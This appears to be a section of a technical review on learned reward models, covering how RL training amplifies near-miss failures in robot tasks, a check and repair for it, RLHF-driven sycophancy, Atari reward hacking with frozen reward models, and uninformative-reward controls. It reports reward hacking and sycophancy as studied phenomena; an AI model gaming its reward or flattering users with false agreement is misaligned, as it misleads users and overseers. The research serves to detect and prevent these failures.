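average reward − β × average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

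where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the policy move a long way in pursuit of reward. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise this total, so r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) must be the same for every attempt. Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding up all attempts with the same outcome gives the rule:

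new share = old share × (outcome's average of exp(r / β)) / (overall average of exp(r / β))

For the drawer task, suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt scores exactly the average for its outcome. Successes average 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures average 0.61. The overall average is 0.32, so other failures average about 0.18.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Predicted share | Measured share |
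|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

Training multiplies the first two shares by almost the same amount, while the third shrinks. The close match is partly luck, because 0.5 is only an illustrative value. Luo and colleagues made a stricter comparison by weighting each of the 512 starting attempts by its own score and choosing β to match the measured rise in reward. This predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The rule correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer failures, perhaps because it can only reweight existing behaviour, while real training also creates new behaviour.

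When β is large, the policy hardly changes, and the rule is simpler. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. A near miss easily scores above average when the starting policy is poor, because the many obvious failures keep the average low. If the starting policy had succeeded in 80% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%, the same scores would give an overall average of about 0.61. Wrong-drawer failures would then score no higher than average and would hardly become more common, even though the reward model would be just as bad at telling the drawers apart.

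With a smaller β, the highest scores matter most. In the example, a β of 0.1 gives about 61% successes, 37% wrong-drawer failures and 2% others. If near misses get the highest scores, strong training can replace successes with near misses. The team saw this in a simpler set-up, where the policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 random inputs to give it. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. Developers would notice a falling success rate, but the milder case is easier to miss because successes rise along with wrong-drawer failures.

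### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so developers can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test set, which took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a near miss or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the near misses' average score with the average of the attempts they could replace. If the near misses score higher, expect training to make them more common.

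The last step requires knowing which attempts a near miss would replace. In the drawer task, it could replace any attempt. Luo and colleagues also tested a stacking task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and a second cube served as a decoy. The starting policy picked a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, and this near miss should be compared only with successes.

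Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. The team predicted harm when a decoy of nearly the same red was in that position, and no harm when the two cubes were swapped. They also predicted no harm when training mixed near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low.

| Task | Reward | Near misses' score | Score to compare | Prediction | Near misses before and after |
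|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | more* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | more | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | more | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | more* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no more | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | more | 20% → 69% |
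| Stacking, decoy in first position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no more | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, mixed decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no more | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no more | 20% → 0% |

(An asterisk marks a prediction made after training. "More" means more near misses than training on the true reward produces. The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.)

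All nine predictions were correct, and the team made seven of them in advance. This is strong evidence for the rule in these settings, although the nine studies cover only two tasks and two reward models. The choice of comparison also mattered in the stacking task. If the team had compared decoy stacks with all attempts, the check would have raised false alarms in both harmless arrangements that used the original Robometer reward, where the overall averages were only 0.34 and 0.30.

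People can label the trials when no simulator is available. The real robot's starting policy needed only 120 trials, few enough for people to watch and label. Robometer's scores on those videos averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the check fails, training more gently only slows the harm. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score a video received under the wrong instruction, such as "open the top drawer". This made things worse because the resulting score ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes about 80% of the time.

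Their successful repair changes the video instead of the reward model. After each simulated attempt, the system returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position and redraws the frames, which Robometer then scores. If the robot opened only the wrong drawer, the new video shows its arm moving beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

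Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%.

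Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the reset made the difference. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule gave no reward for almost all of them.

The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator during training and works only when the near miss involves the wrong object. It would not help with a peg that isn't fully seated, because the peg is the object the instruction names. Another option is to train a small classifier on known outcomes. The team trained its drawer classifier on 384 labelled attempts, and using it as the reward for the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures.

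### Flattery follows the same rule

Language models can make a similar mistake when a user states a false belief. Correcting the user is the success, and a pleasant answer that agrees is the near miss. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same rule for this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the simple version, where the model either agrees or corrects, light training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model splits between the two. If it almost never agrees with a false belief, the change is small because training has little agreement to multiply.

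They trace the difference in scores back to the preference labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer directly affect this difference. It depends on the average of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer. As a result, the type of answer that wins more comparisons can get a lower average score. Suppose evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The agreeing answer then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting answers a slightly higher average score.

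Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions.

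They then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour. A language model wrote several answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers made the final answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but picking the highest-scoring answer is simpler than training a model. CRITICHACK's experiments are a stronger test of the rule because they changed the policy itself and most of the predictions were made in advance.

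Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent any increase. In the notation used above, it is

β log(average of exp(r / β) for agreeing answers / average of exp(r / β) for correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest one to ordinary RLHF that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model. They have not tested the penalty in training. It would also need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses.

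### Behaviour that nobody has named

Both the check and the penalty require someone to have identified the near miss first. An evaluator who had labelled the drawer attempts only as successes or failures would have found nothing wrong. Watching the highest-scoring attempts may help to find the near miss. Among nearly 21,000 attempts by the second starting policy and policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-drawer failures.

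Testing the reward model on attempts from the starting policy can miss behaviour that the policy rarely shows. Suppose a trick occurs once in 1,000 attempts and deserves a score of 0 but gets 1, while all other attempts correctly score 0.3. A batch of 512 attempts would miss the trick 60% of the time, and the reward model's average error would be only 0.001. By the rule, training with a β of 0.5 would raise the trick's share of attempts from 0.1% to 0.4%, while a β of 0.1 would raise it to about 52%.

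Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough average error on a given dataset guarantees good behaviour, but however low a developer sets the error threshold, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model meets it and still leads to a bad policy. This happens because the average gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the data, and training can make that behaviour common. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not fully remove the problem.

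### Why frozen reward models fail

In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best training run in each game, froze it so that it received no new labels, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though its reward model was informative from the first step, which could have made learning easier.

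In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. The reward model's predictions rose sharply while the game score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. These reward models came from successful runs, so they were good enough for the agents that had trained alongside them. But a new agent can behave differently as it learns, in ways the old labels may not cover.

Fresh labels can close such loopholes. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it also appears in the clips that people compare, and they can mark it as worse. The exploit's learned reward then falls, so training reinforces it less. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With continued labelling, they still saw temporary drops in the score while the learned reward rose, especially when labels contained errors. The correction depends on people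 recognising the exploit, so it would not work for a wrong answer that evaluators find convincing.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in Pong when they collected labels only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Early clips show an untrained agent missing the ball, so labels on them can teach the reward model that missing is bad but not much about how to win a point.

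*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, uses the term "relearning failures" for cases in which a learned reward fails to train a new policy. They note that earlier work mostly judged a reward by the agent that had trained alongside it. Training a second agent from scratch is a harder test, which developers need to run if they plan to reuse a reward model.

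### When the accuracy belongs to another output

A reward model may also be highly accurate on an output that the agent never receives. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a robot reward model on simulated household tasks. All versions first learned from progress labels based on elapsed time. One then also learned from comparisons between successful and failed attempts, and another from events within an attempt. If a robot drops a cup, for example, this last version should predict less progress after the drop than before it.

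The version trained on comparisons picked the successful attempt in an average of 98.3% of pairs across four test tasks. But when the team used each version to train policies on those tasks, the success rate averaged over the whole training period was 19.4% with this version and 36.7% with the one trained on events. The version trained on progress labels alone gave 19.6%, so adding comparisons had no measurable benefit.

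The model used separate output layers for comparisons and progress estimates, and only the progress estimates served as the reward. Learning to compare whole attempts changed the parts that the two outputs share, but it didn't teach the model to lower its progress estimate at the moment of a drop. In the drawer case, by contrast, the tested score was itself the reward, and the average hid a weak spot. The result therefore isn't evidence that preference labels are useless in the standard method, where the comparisons train the reward directly.

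A reward model can rank outcomes in the right order but still get the scale wrong. Nie and colleagues trained another version of their model on events alone, without progress labels. It was the best at predicting a drop in progress after a setback, doing so in 59% of comparisons, against 54% for the version trained on both. But its estimates typically varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, compared with 0.51 for the other version. Policies trained on it averaged 8.3% success because such small differences gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. Multiplying the estimates by a constant might have recovered some of the signal, but the team kept the scale fixed.

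## When does a good result say nothing about the learned reward?

An agent can do well on a task even if its reward model has learned almost nothing. The recordings it trains on may already show good behaviour, the simulator may reveal the goal, or the agent may have had the skill before training. To check for this, researchers can retrain the same agent with a reward that contains no information about the task, such as random numbers, zero or another constant. If the score barely changes, the success is not evidence that the reward model learned anything useful.

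### Recordings that make the reward unnecessary

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran this control on D4RL, a popular collection of such recordings, by replacing every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. Separately, they learned a reward from a small number of synthetic comparisons. The table shows both results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

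| Recordings | Better of zero and constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 86 |
| Merging traffic, random control | −73 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah, random movement | 80 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 104 | 94 |

Only the mazes and the traffic task are good evidence for the learned reward, although all six tasks look like successes in the last column. The maze recordings show trips to many random places, so copying them doesn't take the agent to any particular goal. In a small study with six people, the agent scored 122.6 on the medium maze with human labels, compared with 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with zero reward.

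A constant-reward control is informative only if the agent can use the true reward. Shin and colleagues' agent, trained on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant one. The same algorithm scored 4,096 with the true reward on medium-skill recordings, so the expert result mostly shows that the agent learned badly.

The same caution applies to some earlier findings. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* found similar scores with human and synthetic labels on most of its datasets. People may have labelled well, or the labels may have had little effect on scores on those datasets.

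### Why staying close to the recordings can be enough

Shin and colleagues show that the algorithm behind these scores copies the recordings if every reward is zero. This explains why agents succeed with expert recordings, but not why some do better than the behaviour they learned from. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many such cases when they trained agents on three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives average scores over ten runs with one algorithm, ATAC.

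| Recordings | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium skill | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

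Li and colleagues explain this by combining a property of the algorithm with a property of the data. An offline agent can't test what happens outside its recordings, so many algorithms assume that unfamiliar situations will turn out badly. In effect, the agent maximises its given reward only among policies that stay in situations the recordings cover. They call this a survival instinct.

Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so they don't show what happens after a fall, and the agent avoids falling whatever the reward. Longer recordings also tend to have higher scores, because a robot that stays up keeps moving forward. An agent that avoids situations missing from the recordings therefore hops well. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so they lack this bias, and with wrong rewards the agent did no better than imitation. When recordings come from many policies, the agent can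 stay in familiar situations in many ways, and it needs the reward to choose among them.

Li and colleagues propose a measure of how far the data alone leads to good behaviour:

bias = J* / (J* − lowest score with a wrong reward)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible score. If J* is 100, the bias is about 11.8 for the first row of the table and 1.7 for the fourth. A low value doesn't prove that the true reward helps, though. On recordings of a randomly moving Hopper, the bias is only 1.2, yet the agent scored 5.6 with the true reward and between 18.4 and 30.5 with the wrong ones.

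The result also depends on the algorithm. On the medium-skill Walker recordings, another common method, CQL, scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. The control therefore has to use the same algorithm as the experiment it checks. Li and colleagues also chose each agent's settings by its score on the true reward, so the agents trained with wrong rewards got some indirect benefit from the true reward.

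### Episodes that end at the wrong moment

An agent that explores for itself has no recordings to stay close to, but the simulator's rule for ending episodes can still reveal the goal. Many simulators end the episode when the robot falls. With a reward of 1 at every step, a robot that falls after 50 steps collects 50, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000, so even this constant reward trains the robot to balance. If success ends the episode instead, a reward of −1 per step trains the agent to finish quickly. A reward model that gives every step the same score could therefore appear to have learned either task. Comparisons between equally long clips don't determine that score, so whether it helps or harms can be a matter of luck.

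Christiano and colleagues removed the information that episode endings give about failure. When a robot fell, the episode continued, and the true reward included a penalty for the fall. They also hid the endings of Atari games, and the synthetic labels penalised each ending in every game except Pong. The agent could then learn that falling or dying was bad only through the labels. This makes their successes better evidence about the learned reward than the same scores in an unmodified simulator. But hiding the endings also changes the task, as happened in Seaquest, where the submarine never surfaced. For a fair comparison, the agent trained on the true reward needs the same modified version.

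Li and colleagues did the opposite in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They ended each episode at success and marked the goal as a final state. Trained with ATAC, the arm then inserted a peg in 82% of attempts with the true reward and 92% with the reversed reward, compared with 58% for imitation. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps, whether it succeeds or fails, and the team does not expect the data to be biased in this way.

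Zero reward is too weak a control for an agent that explores, because it gives the agent nothing to learn from. Constant rewards of 1 and −1 at every step are worth testing too. Random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so they act much like a positive constant.

### Language models that improve on wrong rewards

Something similar happens when language models train on mathematics problems. The reward in these experiments normally comes from an automatic check rather than from people, but the control works the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. It also reports that models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

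Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether the effect depends on what a model can already do. They measured existing ability by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. They then trained two models with correct rewards, random rewards, deliberately incorrect rewards and rewards for answer format alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent on mathematics (MATH-500), problems that define new operations (Operation) and logic puzzles (SynLogic).

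| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
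| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By the team's measure, Qwen was already strong in mathematics and both models were strong on Operation. Those are the three rows where both random and incorrect rewards helped, while correct rewards helped in every row. The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on SynLogic, and incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on a test of counterfactual reasoning, where the team had classed them as strong.

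Training with correct rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 30.2 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 16.7. Only the 13.5-point difference is evidence that the content of the reward mattered.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Wu and colleagues object that neither of their models could reconstruct any of the Operation problems, yet both improved on them with random rewards. Contamination may inflate the mathematics results, but it can't be the whole explanation.

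The starting score may also be too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points out that the prompt format is unfamiliar to the untrained model, which probably hides some of its ability. In the table, rewarding format alone raised Qwen to 55.3 on MATH-500, almost as high as random rewards did. The prompt format explains much less of the result on Operation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, with random rewards, the limit training places on each update mainly affects how varied the answers are.

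A later experiment suggests that the effect is not limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with an instruction to solve the maths problem and rewards decided by coin toss. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the strings nor the rewards could have taught the model mathematics, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use. A low starting score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a skill.

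### When the benchmark's reward is the problem

The opposite mistake is to blame a reward model for a fault in the benchmark. Meta-World's reward includes points for partial progress, such as grasping an object, but researchers usually report how often the arm completes the task. Suppose an attempt lasts 500 steps, and each step earns 4 points for holding a door handle or 10 points if the door is open. A policy that always holds the handle but never opens the door collects about 2,000 points. A policy that opens the door almost immediately in 35% of attempts, and earns nothing in the others, averages about 1,750. Even a perfect copy of this reward would give a higher score to the policy that never opens the door.

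In some of Li and colleagues' experiments, the ATAC agent did better when trained on the reverse of the benchmark's true reward. It opened a window in 51% of attempts with the true reward and 100% with the reversed one, and closed a box in 20% and 53%. Overfitting or trouble planning over long tasks could produce such results even if the true reward is sound. Whatever the cause, a reward model that accurately reproduced the true reward would look like a failure if developers judged it only by that agent's success rate.

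Success rates alone can't show why one method outperforms another. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared a method that learns a reward with one that learns a policy directly from preferences. The direct method did worse at opening a door on all four datasets (39% success against 48% on one of them), but better at picking objects from a bin on all four. A mismatch between reward and success could contribute to this reversal, as could differences between the methods. To find out, researchers would have to compare total reward with success on the same attempts.

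A benchmark can also score things that evaluators cannot see. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor forces, which don't show up in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. Otherwise, a reward model that matched people's preferences perfectly could still have scored badly.

### Checks for a reported success

A success is useful evidence about a type of task if it passes four checks:

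1. Train the same agent on the true reward, the learned reward and several uninformative rewards, with equal tuning and several runs of each.
2. Watch the agent trained on the true reward to confirm that it does what people want.
3. Calculate (learned − control) / (true − control), using the best score from an uninformative reward as the control. In the small maze this gives 93%. On HalfCheetah's medium-skill recordings, the true reward beats the control by only 3 points, so even a perfect reward model could prove little.
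4. Repeat the comparison with episode endings hidden. For a language model, use a second model family and a test published after both models were trained.

If the task has no true reward, developers can teach two opposite goals from the same data. Shin and colleagues did this with 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a swinging pole. In the recordings, the pole turned in each direction while in view for about 72 of 200 steps. The trained agent turned it clockwise for 128 steps when the labels favoured clockwise turns, and counterclockwise for 190 when they favoured the opposite. Only the labels had changed, so an uninformative reward could not have produced both results.
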